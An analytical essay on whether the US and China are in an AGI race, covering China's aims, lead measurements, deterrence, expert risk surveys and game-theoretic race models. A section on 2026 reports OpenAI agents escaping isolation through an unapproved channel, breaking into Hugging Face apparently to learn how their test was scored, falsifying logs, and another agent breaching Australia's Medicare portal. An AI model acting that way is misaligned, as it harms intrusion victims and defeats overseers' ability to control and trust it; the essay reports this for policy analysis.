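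DeepSeek's ownership may be more revealing. The company is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, according to Asia Society, and its valuation rests partly on expected state support. Triolo wrote in 2025 that the companies building China's best models were all civilian, with few or no links to the armed forces. That is compatible with state ownership, but state ownership brings DeepSeek a small step closer to the kind of favoured company he expects to see in a real race. DeepSeek also intends to keep publishing its models, which counts against the idea that it is in one.

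### Beijing and the calls to slow down

In September 2026 the Chinese government rejected Amodei's proposal to slow the development of AI. The rejection is poor evidence of what China wants, though supporters of the race can cite it as proof that China won't stop. The proposal was also meant to keep the United States ahead, so even a Chinese government with no interest in AGI would have objected to it.

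Beijing supports human control of AI, international cooperation and continued development, but in its public reply it did not offer to slow down on fairer terms. A country in second place has an obvious reason to oppose a pause, which would leave it behind.

That reason could weaken as China catches up. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, the leaders talk about safety more. Lu doesn't know whether this reflects real concern or a wish to look responsible. China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves.

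### What follows for American policy

The public evidence is consistent with China being a fast follower. The government wants AI throughout the economy and its own supply of chips, and several companies want AGI, but nobody outside China has found a national crash programme to build it. A secret programme is possible, although its chips and staff would be hard to hide. This judgement could go out of date quickly, because the state could move chips and money to a few companies long before it announced a change of policy.

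If China is already racing, supporters of an American race are right that it would be dangerous for the United States to stop alone. They would still have to show that the United States could control what it built. Tegmark's argument for a joint halt would still hold, but he would have to persuade a Chinese government that had already committed to building AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh would be wrong about China's present aims, though he might still be right that American behaviour helped shape them.

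If China isn't racing, the United States has more time than Aschenbrenner supposed, and its own crash programme might create the rival it fears. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that supporters of racing usually claim China would race whatever the United States did. Their case depends heavily on that claim, because otherwise American restraint could prevent the race. If China isn't racing, it might also give up little by signing a treaty. But Chinese officials who thought AGI was far off might see no reason to accept inspectors in their data centres, or might ask for access to American chips in return.

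If China is following fast, American companies largely set the pace for both countries, so a modest slowdown is less risky than it looks. A long halt would be riskier, because a capable follower could eventually pass a leader that stood still. A follower may also copy a dangerous capability before anyone has learned to control it, so Tegmark would still need China to join any lasting agreement.

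## What a lead is worth and how likely loss of control is

If Chinese companies are a few months behind American ones, the case for racing depends on how much that lead is worth. It might let one country dominate the other or make little lasting difference. The case also depends on how likely the leader is to lose control of what it builds, since a state gains nothing from an AI it can't control. Supporters and opponents of the race disagree most about these two questions, and there is little evidence on either.

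### How a lead of months could become decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for "complete world domination", a definition Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, China would expect that if the United States alone had superintelligence, either the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power.

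Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect such a lead to come from AI that speeds up its own development. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI systems could write better software and training methods for their successors, design better chips, and help factories make more of them. Software could improve fastest, because that doesn't require building anything physical. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already be an early stage of AI speeding up its own development. They quote the Forethought researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" unless the world agrees to slow down.

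Suppose two countries advance along the same path, one six months behind the other. If AI doubles in capability every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same six months make the leader's AI 64 times as capable. (The ratio is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time.) Capability has no natural unit, so these numbers only illustrate how the gap can widen while the delay stays the same. In both cases, the follower will match the leader's current AI in six months. To dominate, the leader must turn its AI into some other kind of power before then, or use it to slow the follower down.

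Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two advantages a lead might bring: a "wonder weapon" that could break through cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems, or economic growth fast enough to shift the balance of power. The article quotes a report that compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But better weapons alone might not have been enough for the Spaniards, who also had tens of thousands of indigenous allies and were helped by smallpox, which killed much of the Aztec capital's population before it fell.

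### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

James Fearon thinks that even superintelligence would probably not let a country conquer a nuclear power. He writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) that nuclear weapons changed world politics because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To remove that threat, a country with AGI would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons in a surprise attack or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

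A surprise attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon doubts that any AI, however intelligent, could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success, because the necessary information would not exist. The rival could also add decoys or choose its routes at random, and an AI can't predict random choices that it can't observe.

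He finds a near-perfect missile defence even less likely, partly because a state can deliver a nuclear bomb without a missile. A cyberattack might disable a rival's communications, but probably only for a while, and governments can disconnect their most important systems from outside networks. He expects that states that felt less secure would build new weapons to restore deterrence, at some cost and some danger.

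His main example is North Korea. Its economy is tiny compared with its enemies' economies, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. He concludes that even enormous economic growth would not let the winner of an AGI race take over a nuclear-armed loser.

Fearon's argument weakens the fear of conquest more than the fear of decline. North Korea's government is secure, but the country is poor and isolated. A nuclear arsenal might likewise save China's Communist Party from being overthrown without keeping China a great power, so it would prevent only one of the two outcomes that IAPS describes. American leaders would hardly accept North Korea's position for their own country either.

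He also accepts that the first country to use AGI well in battle could gain some advantage. Drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China in the opening of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders once several countries had it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground. If so, the security dilemma would be milder than many analysts fear.

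Rendall and colleagues object that people may be no better at judging what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal than gorillas are at judging how humans might defeat them. Fearon had asked how anyone can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of, and Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine.

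That is a fair warning against too much confidence, but it doesn't help the case for racing. Fearon compares arguments that assume AGI could have any power at all to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He points out that if AGI could do anything physics permits, nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. The sensible response would then be to stop everyone from building it.

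### Theft, copying and slow adoption

A decisive advantage may require a lead much longer than a few months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little advantage over one at level 29. The trailing country would also have several ways to stay close.

The rival might steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose highest level can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. They didn't expect the leading AI companies, which most observers put at level 2 or 3 in 2025, to reach level 4 or 5 within months. In the RAND volume, the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage mentions a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and a reported theft of trade secrets from Google. A thief also needs enough chips to run and improve a stolen model, so export controls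 reduce the model's value without making it worthless.

Learning from a better model's answers is easier than stealing the model. Brundage and co-author Grace Werner add that successive increases in computing power and data seem to yield less and less. If so, catching up takes fewer resources than pulling ahead. AI systems could reverse this by discovering much better training methods, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the question open.

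Like Bauschard, Fearon doubts that a brilliant design would quickly become a weapon. He writes that people would have to build factories, settle thousands of details and teach an army to fight in a new way, and that they would disagree about who should bear the costs. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, studied earlier technologies with many uses and concluded that AI is unlikely to bring rapid military dominance.

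These delays affect the follower too, so they don't by themselves shorten the lead. If both countries need three years to turn a design into a working force, the one with a six-month lead still gets its force six months earlier. But the delay gives the rival time to see what is coming and either copy it or prepare a defence. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains may go to the country that best uses AI to reorganise its defence industry, which need not be the country with the best model.

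### How far the followers trail

The best available measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest closed models are American, and most of the strongest open ones are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into an index of general ability. It reported on 29 May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its previous estimate, in October 2025, was three months.

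Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a narrower measure, how well models carry out cyberattacks in controlled tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, covers two Chinese models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by about five months on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the long ones.

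| Published | What the tests measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2025** | General ability (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| **May 2026** | General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| **July 2026** | Cyber ability (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| **October 2026** | Cyber ability (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The rows don't show a trend, because the tests differ. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so by its own measure the gap had narrowed. But AISI warned that this did not predict how soon open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps it had seen. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Moonshot's new model was still significantly below the latest closed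 models.

Four months may also be too low an estimate of the gap in general ability. Epoch put the average gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap "almost by a factor of two". But its private results might exaggerate the gap if outside companies ran the Chinese models badly.

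The gap between open and closed models only approximates the gap between China and America, because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, although Epoch scored its Qwen 3.6 Max slightly below Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6. Both American and Chinese companies may also have better models in their laboratories than the ones they sell. A Chinese lag of four to eight months seems a reasonable estimate for 2026. This is at the lower end of the six to twelve months that Amodei considers the largest lead American laboratories usually have.

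### What a few months would buy

A lag this short makes dominance harder. Suppose an American company built a superintelligence and a Chinese company built a similar one six months later. To dominate, the United States would have to design new weapons, make them in large numbers and use them, or at least threaten to, within those six months. A leader could instead use its head start to sabotage the follower's data centres, which might greatly extend its lead but would risk war with a nuclear power.

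A shorter lead also leaves less time for safety work. If China kept going at full speed, a lead of four to eight months would allow at most that much extra time, well short of the year or two Amodei wants.

Developers can't withdraw open models once people have downloaded them. AISI points out that users can often remove a model's safeguards, and that its developer can't monitor how they use it. A dangerous ability that one American company restricts could therefore be available to almost anyone half a year later. It could also be cheap to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost AISI an estimated $0.28 a task, against $12.50 for the older Anthropic model it matched.

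Supporters of the race can answer that these measurements all date from when people still did most AI research. If AI takes over that work, the country with the most computing power might quickly gain a large lead, and the lags of 2025 and 2026 would no longer be a guide to future ones. This is possible, but it is a forecast, and the evidence so far points to a close contest. That should also reassure anyone afraid of coming second, because if a six-month lead is too short for the United States to dominate China, it is probably too short for China to dominate the United States.

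### What AI researchers expect

The danger is harder to measure than the lead, because a permanent loss of control has never happened. The largest survey of expert opinion is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts and several universities. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of the people they contacted replied, and each respondent answered only some of the questions.

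The median researcher surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Roussel and colleagues note that between 38% and 51% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question. But about 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

The answers changed with the wording of the question. The median rose from 5% to 10% when the question specified that the catastrophe resulted from people's inability to control AI. A disaster from one cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so at least some of these numbers can't be careful estimates. Different researchers answered the two versions, so the group could contradict itself without anyone noticing.

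Another problem is that the survey by Grace and colleagues is three years old, from before companies sold agents that could work alone for hours. In 2022 the researchers surveyed had expected AI to have an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, but a year later they said 2047. Since their forecast moved 13 years in a single year, the survey is a weak guide to what the same people would say now.

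Grace and colleagues asked about the future of AI in general, including futures in which countries cooperate, so their survey also doesn't measure how much risk a race would add. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless base their 15% figure for a racing state on it. The finding that up to half of researchers see a 10% risk doesn't mean the risk is 50%, but the survey does show that concern is common among people who build AI. Rendall and colleagues cite another of its results, that 40% of researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

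The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and colleagues published in February, concludes that existing AI systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working without supervision. It adds that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from evaluators. Experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was, and the report gives no single probability.

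### What the agents did in 2026

Five months later, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to accounts published in August by OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. It seems the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack were mainly trying to find out how the test they were taking was scored.

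Training rewards an AI for measurable results, and the measure never captures everything its designers want. Researchers had worried for years that a capable system would knowingly break rules to score well on the measure, and Rendall and colleagues cite the attack as an example. The attack also showed that keeping agents separate is harder than OpenAI had assumed, and that large groups of agents can cooperate on something nobody asked for.

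OpenAI's delay in tracing the attack may be more worrying than the attack itself. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. It was even slower to find and report the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal that June. Companies run agents billions of times, so a failure rate of one in ten million would still produce 100 incidents in every billion runs. People can't watch that many runs closely, so they increasingly have to rely on other AI systems to do it, which is a step along the passive path to losing control.

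But OpenAI did regain control, and the public accounts don't suggest that the agents had a lasting plan to gain power or could have survived a determined effort to shut them down. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the International AI Safety Report's judgement about the systems of early 2026. It shows that some elements of a loss of control exist, but not how close AI systems are to one that people couldn't reverse.

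### How sceptics read the same evidence

A sceptic can explain the Hugging Face attack as a failure of ordinary computer security. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so it isn't surprising that they hacked, and the barriers around the test were weaker than the company thought. METR's account that the agents were trying to understand a score fits this reading. On this view, better tests and stronger barriers would address the problem without a halt to development.

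The explanation is plausible, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the worry about loss of control doesn't depend on an AI hating people or wanting power for its own sake. Rendall and colleagues recall Stephen Hawking's comparison with a hydroelectric project whose engineers flood an anthill though they have nothing against ants. An AI that breaks into computers to improve its score could do far more damage if it were more capable, even if its aim were just as trivial.

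Sceptics can also point out that engineers learn from accidents. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied crashes, and OpenAI now knows about a weakness it had missed. This works as long as each accident is small enough to survive and visible enough to study. Some faults are harder to see in models that recognise when they are being tested, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs. Investigators discovered those logs, but they cannot count any attempts at concealment that succeeded.

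The step from misbehaviour to permanent loss of control is the hardest to assess. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it "hard to be extremely confident" that the risk was large or that it didn't exist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think nobody can settle the question before much more capable systems exist. The events of 2026 should make people think it more likely that agents will sometimes act against their builders' wishes and that the builders won't notice in time. Those events are much weaker evidence about whether a future system could keep people from ever regaining control, so estimates of 2% and 30% both remain defensible.

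### Which beliefs lead to which policy

| | Loss of control seems unlikely | Loss of control seems likely |
|---|---|---|
| **The winner could dominate** | Race for the longest possible lead | Seek a joint halt, but fear being left behind |
| **The winner could not dominate** | Compete as with other technologies | Hold back, even if the rival doesn't |

Aschenbrenner belongs at the top left. Amodei agrees with him about how much a lead is worth but takes the danger more seriously, so he wants the United States to have a lead it can use to work on safety. This makes sense only if the lead is long enough to make a difference, so his position depends heavily on the measured lag.

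Fearon belongs in the bottom row, but he says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. His chapter is therefore an argument against a reckless race, and someone who accepts it could still favour either policy in that row. Tegmark belongs in the right-hand column, and the row hardly matters to him because he expects that nobody will control the AGI that wins the race.

Beliefs about the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control tend to move together, although Roussel and colleagues treat the two as separate quantities. As Katzke and Futerman pointed out, a sudden leap in capability raises both. Slow progress would give researchers longer to work on control, but it would also give rivals longer to catch up. People who expect fast progress will therefore tend towards the top right of the table, and people who expect slow progress towards the bottom left.

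The case for racing is strongest if AI improves fast enough to overwhelm a nuclear power and stays under control throughout. That could happen if alignment turns out to be easy. But it's also possible that no country can win the race and people lose control of AI anyway. This doesn't require fast progress, because people could lose control gradually by handing over one decision after another to AI.

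## When racing is the rational choice

A government may do best for itself by racing even if it fears losing control of AGI, or by holding back even if it expects the winner to dominate the world. Its best choice depends on the combination of the prize, the danger and its rival's behaviour, which economists, philosophers and political scientists have modelled mathematically. Their models can show how large the prize and the danger must each be before a self-interested government should change course, but can't establish how large either one is.

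### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a model that several later researchers have extended. Teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

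A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. The second team's AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *d*, so that is what overtaking is worth. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore stays behind as long as

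*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.4 and the risk drops to 60%. The second team never wins, but the leader takes risks to stay ahead of it.

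This result supports Amodei's case for a long lead, since a lead as large as the enmity lets the leader be completely safe. But the result holds because a team in this model has nothing to gain from its lead except safety, while a real government might use the lead to get further ahead.

### More rivals and more knowledge

With more teams, the second-best is likely to be closer to the best. If capabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so the average risk of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

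Armstrong and colleagues also compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or all capabilities are public. The table applies their formulas to capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. A team that drops every precaution gains 1 point, enough to offset a capability gap of half that range.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
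|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| **Only their own** | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| **Everyone's** | 42% | 23% | 67% |

When a team doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, it can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result. The cut would make its AI more dangerous in every case where it was going to win anyway, so with only two teams, neither cuts safety. Once teams know their own capability, weak ones have a reason to risk cutting safety. When all capabilities are public, two teams that are close together can see that a small cut would decide the race, so each tries to cut safety more than the other.

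There are exceptions. Public knowledge of the teams' capabilities can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and teams gain a lot from carelessness. More teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

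In 2013 the authors thought that AI researchers were close to the first row of the table, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That description no longer fits well, because American and Chinese companies publish test results for their models, and outside organisations estimate the gap between them in months.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck to the model. In a "decisive" race, the state that performs slightly better is almost sure to win, while in a less decisive one the laggard has a real chance. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only in very decisive races. When luck matters more, close rivals gain less by undercutting each other on safety, so they take more care. States that discover they are far apart also compete less. In an example from the paper's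 2023 draft, public knowledge becomes riskier at a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a state in an even race can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by cutting its safety by 0.1.

Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments knew far better what building a bomb would take. American spending soared, and precautions got less attention. AI may be at a similar stage if developers can count on more computing power to produce better models.

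*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer the disaster if another firm caused it. The paper suggests that consolidation, limits on resources and cautious public investment in a competing project could each help in some circumstances. Consolidation between nations would mean a joint project, which is much harder to arrange than a merger.

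### The price of losing control

At its most hostile, a team in the 2013 model regards defeat and disaster as equally bad. Someone who fears human extinction would rank them very differently. Roussel and colleagues, in their preprint of May 2026, therefore let a disaster be any number of times worse than defeat. Two states choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and each faces four possible outcomes:

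| Outcome for a state | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **It wins and keeps control** | *P* × *s* | 1 |
| **It wins and loses control** | *P* × (1 − *s*) | −*C* |
| **Its rival wins and keeps control** | (1 − *P*) × *t* | 1 − *W* |
| **Its rival wins and loses control** | (1 − *P*) × (1 − *t*) | −*C* |

*P* is the state's chance of winning, *s* is its own safety and *t* is its rival's. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and *C* is the cost of losing control. Multiplying each probability by its value and adding the results gives the state's payoff:

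*P*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *P*)[*t*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *t*)*C*].

The examples below set *W* at 1 and value a safe victory by the rival at 0. If *C* is also 1, losing control is worse than defeat by the same amount that victory is better than defeat. An official who would rather be "dead than Red" would put *C* at zero or below.

Racing lowers a state's safety from 1 to 0.85, reflecting a 15% risk taken from surveys of researchers, but it raises the state's chance of winning. That chance is 1/(1 + exp(−lead/σ)), where σ measures uncertainty, and racing against a pausing rival adds 0.15 to a state's lead. For equal rivals with σ at 0.1, the lone racer wins with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%, and the pausing state wins the other 18%. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance.

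When *C* is 1, racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57. Pausing alone is worth 0.18 − (0.82 × 0.15), or 0.06. The same calculation gives the rest of the table:

| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***C* = 1** | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| ***C* = 3** | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better for a state whether its rival pauses (0.57 versus 0.50) or races (0.28 versus 0.06). The second row is a trust dilemma, because a state does better to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. Katzke and Futerman argued that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, their argument holds for governments that think losing control would be three times as bad as *C* = 1 implies, but not for governments that set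 *C* at 1.

### Two points where the best choice changes

If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe victory from 50% to 69.49%, a gain of 19.49 percentage points. It also raises the chance of disaster from zero to 12.26%. These balance when *C* is 19.49/12.26, or about 1.6. When *C* is higher than that, a state prefers to pause if its rival does.

If the rival races, a state that also races has a 42.5% chance of a safe victory and faces a 15% risk of disaster. Pausing cuts its chance of a safe victory to 18.24% but reduces the risk of disaster only to 12.26%, because the rival will probably win and may lose control. The state gives up 24.26 percentage points of its chance of a safe victory to reduce the risk of disaster by 2.74 points, which is worthwhile only if *C* is above about 8.9.

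The general formula for this second threshold follows from the payoff function. Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both race, and *Q* its smaller chance when it pauses against a racer. Pausing is at least as good when

*Q* + (1 − *Q*)[*s*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*)*C*] ≥ *P*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *P*)[*s*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*)*C*].

Moving the terms that contain *C* to the left and the rest to the right gives

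*Q*(1 − *s*)*C* ≥ *sW*(*P* − *Q*) − *Q*(1 − *s*).

Dividing both sides by *Q*(1 − *s*) then gives

*C* ≥ *sW*(*P* − *Q*)/[*Q*(1 − *s*)] − 1.

With *P* at 0.5 and *Q* at 0.1824, the right-hand side is about 8.9. One intermediate equation in the preprint's appendix contains an error. Taken literally, it would make the threshold negative, which would mean that a state should pause even when its rival races, however little it fears disaster. The final formula in the appendix is correct.

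When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, a state's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At *C* = 2, it should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 79% chance that the rival will pause too. The threshold falls to 48% at *C* = 3 and 13% at *C* = 6. The more a government fears losing control, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will pause.

### What a lead and uncertainty do to the choice

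The thresholds are sensitive to the other numbers. The table keeps the rivals equal and changes one number at a time:

| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| ***W* = 1, σ = 0.1** | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| ***W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1** | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| ***W* = 1, σ = 0.2** | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier. Uncertainty (σ) has a surprisingly large effect. Doubling it reduces the second threshold from 8.9 to 2.2, because carelessness then adds less to the chance of winning. σ measures how often the less capable side wins by luck. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one side always wins. σ is the inverse of decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness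 of 10.

In a trust game, a lead can make the laggard race even if it expects its rival to pause. With a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 lead a state can gain by racing, and *C* still at 3, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both pause. It should pause whatever its rival does, because it would probably win anyway and racing mostly adds danger. The laggard's chance of winning is 12% if both pause and 38% if it races alone. If the leader pauses, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.15 from racing and 0.12 from pausing, so it races.

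Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", and it is close to what American opponents of a pause fear China would do. But on these figures, if China races, the United States still does better by pausing (a payoff of 0.45) than by racing too (0.30). To justify racing, a supporter would have to consider losing control less harmful or expect a smaller American lead.

The model's payoff for a joint pause is generous because it assumes that one of the states still builds superintelligence, with no risk. Each state's 0.50 is its half share of that prize. A moratorium that delayed superintelligence for decades might be worth less to an ambitious government. If a joint pause were worth only 0.30 and nothing else changed, the first threshold would double from 1.6 to 3.2.

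### When one racer is enough to cause disaster

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares what a country gains by accelerating with the harm this causes. The first country to build AGI gets *A*, and the second gets *B*. Each has an even chance of being first if both make the same choice, but a country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the danger. Before subtracting *c*, a country that accelerates against a cautious rival can expect to gain (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, they are in a trust game. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2, so the countries are no longer in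 a prisoner's dilemma once *c* is more than 2.

In this model, a cautious country can't reduce the danger at all if its rival accelerates, since both suffer the full harm anyway. Racing is therefore the best response to a rival that races, even if *c* is enormous. Roussel and colleagues reach a different result because a pausing state in their model still sometimes wins and builds a safe system. In both models, a state acting alone can do little about a danger that its rival creates. The RAND model also leaves out any advantage from coming second. A fast follower that could cheaply copy the winner would have a high *B*, and so less reason to race.

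They then let the countries choose over an uncertain number of rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Countries also earn something from ordinary AI along the way. Suppose each country has settled on one policy until AGI arrives, and that *c* in the example is 1, so accelerating alone brings a net gain of 1 when AGI comes. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, restraint can last only if steady progress earns a country at least 1 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 10%, an extra 0.11 per round is enough. A government that believes AGI is imminent therefore has more reason to race, even if it agrees with its rival about everything else. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

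### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) was published in September, soon after Amodei called for slower progress. It models two firms that watch each other continuously and can set their speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race) at any moment. Both want only profit, and no government forces them to slow down.

The model has a safety threshold, the highest capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises at a constant speed, *g*, which is slower than a racing firm's capability grows. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. The hazard, the rate at which disaster then occurs, stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A constant hazard of 0.5 a year means a 39% chance of disaster within a year. A disaster permanently ends both firms'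 profits.

If firms pause above the threshold, the risk continues until safety work catches up, because it comes from AI that already exists. Firms on the threshold can avoid all risk by "pacing", which means advancing together at speed *g*.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), so racing is better for both if the hazard is below that figure. If the rival will race regardless, a leader that slows to the speed of safety gives up (1 − *g*)α in profit growth, so it keeps racing if the hazard is below that amount.

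These two cutoffs separate three regions. In an example that Fudenberg and Koh use, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

| Hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| **Below 0.5** | Only racing |
| **0.5 to 1** | Either racing or pacing |
| **Above 1** | Only pacing |

(If the hazard grows with distance, the authors replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.)

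In the lowest region, the firms prefer the race and aren't trapped in it, because the extra profit outweighs their own expected loss from a disaster. People outside the firms may lose far more, but in the model they have no say in whether the firms race. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted those losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example, the leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and its rival has 0.10. If the leader slows and the rival stops racing once it catches up, both stay safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has wasted its lead and earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing temporarily, compared with 0.3448 by racing from the start. As in a trust game, there are two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on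 what each firm expects the other to do.

In the highest region, the leader gains from even a brief slowdown when its rival never stops racing, so the two firms can't both race forever.

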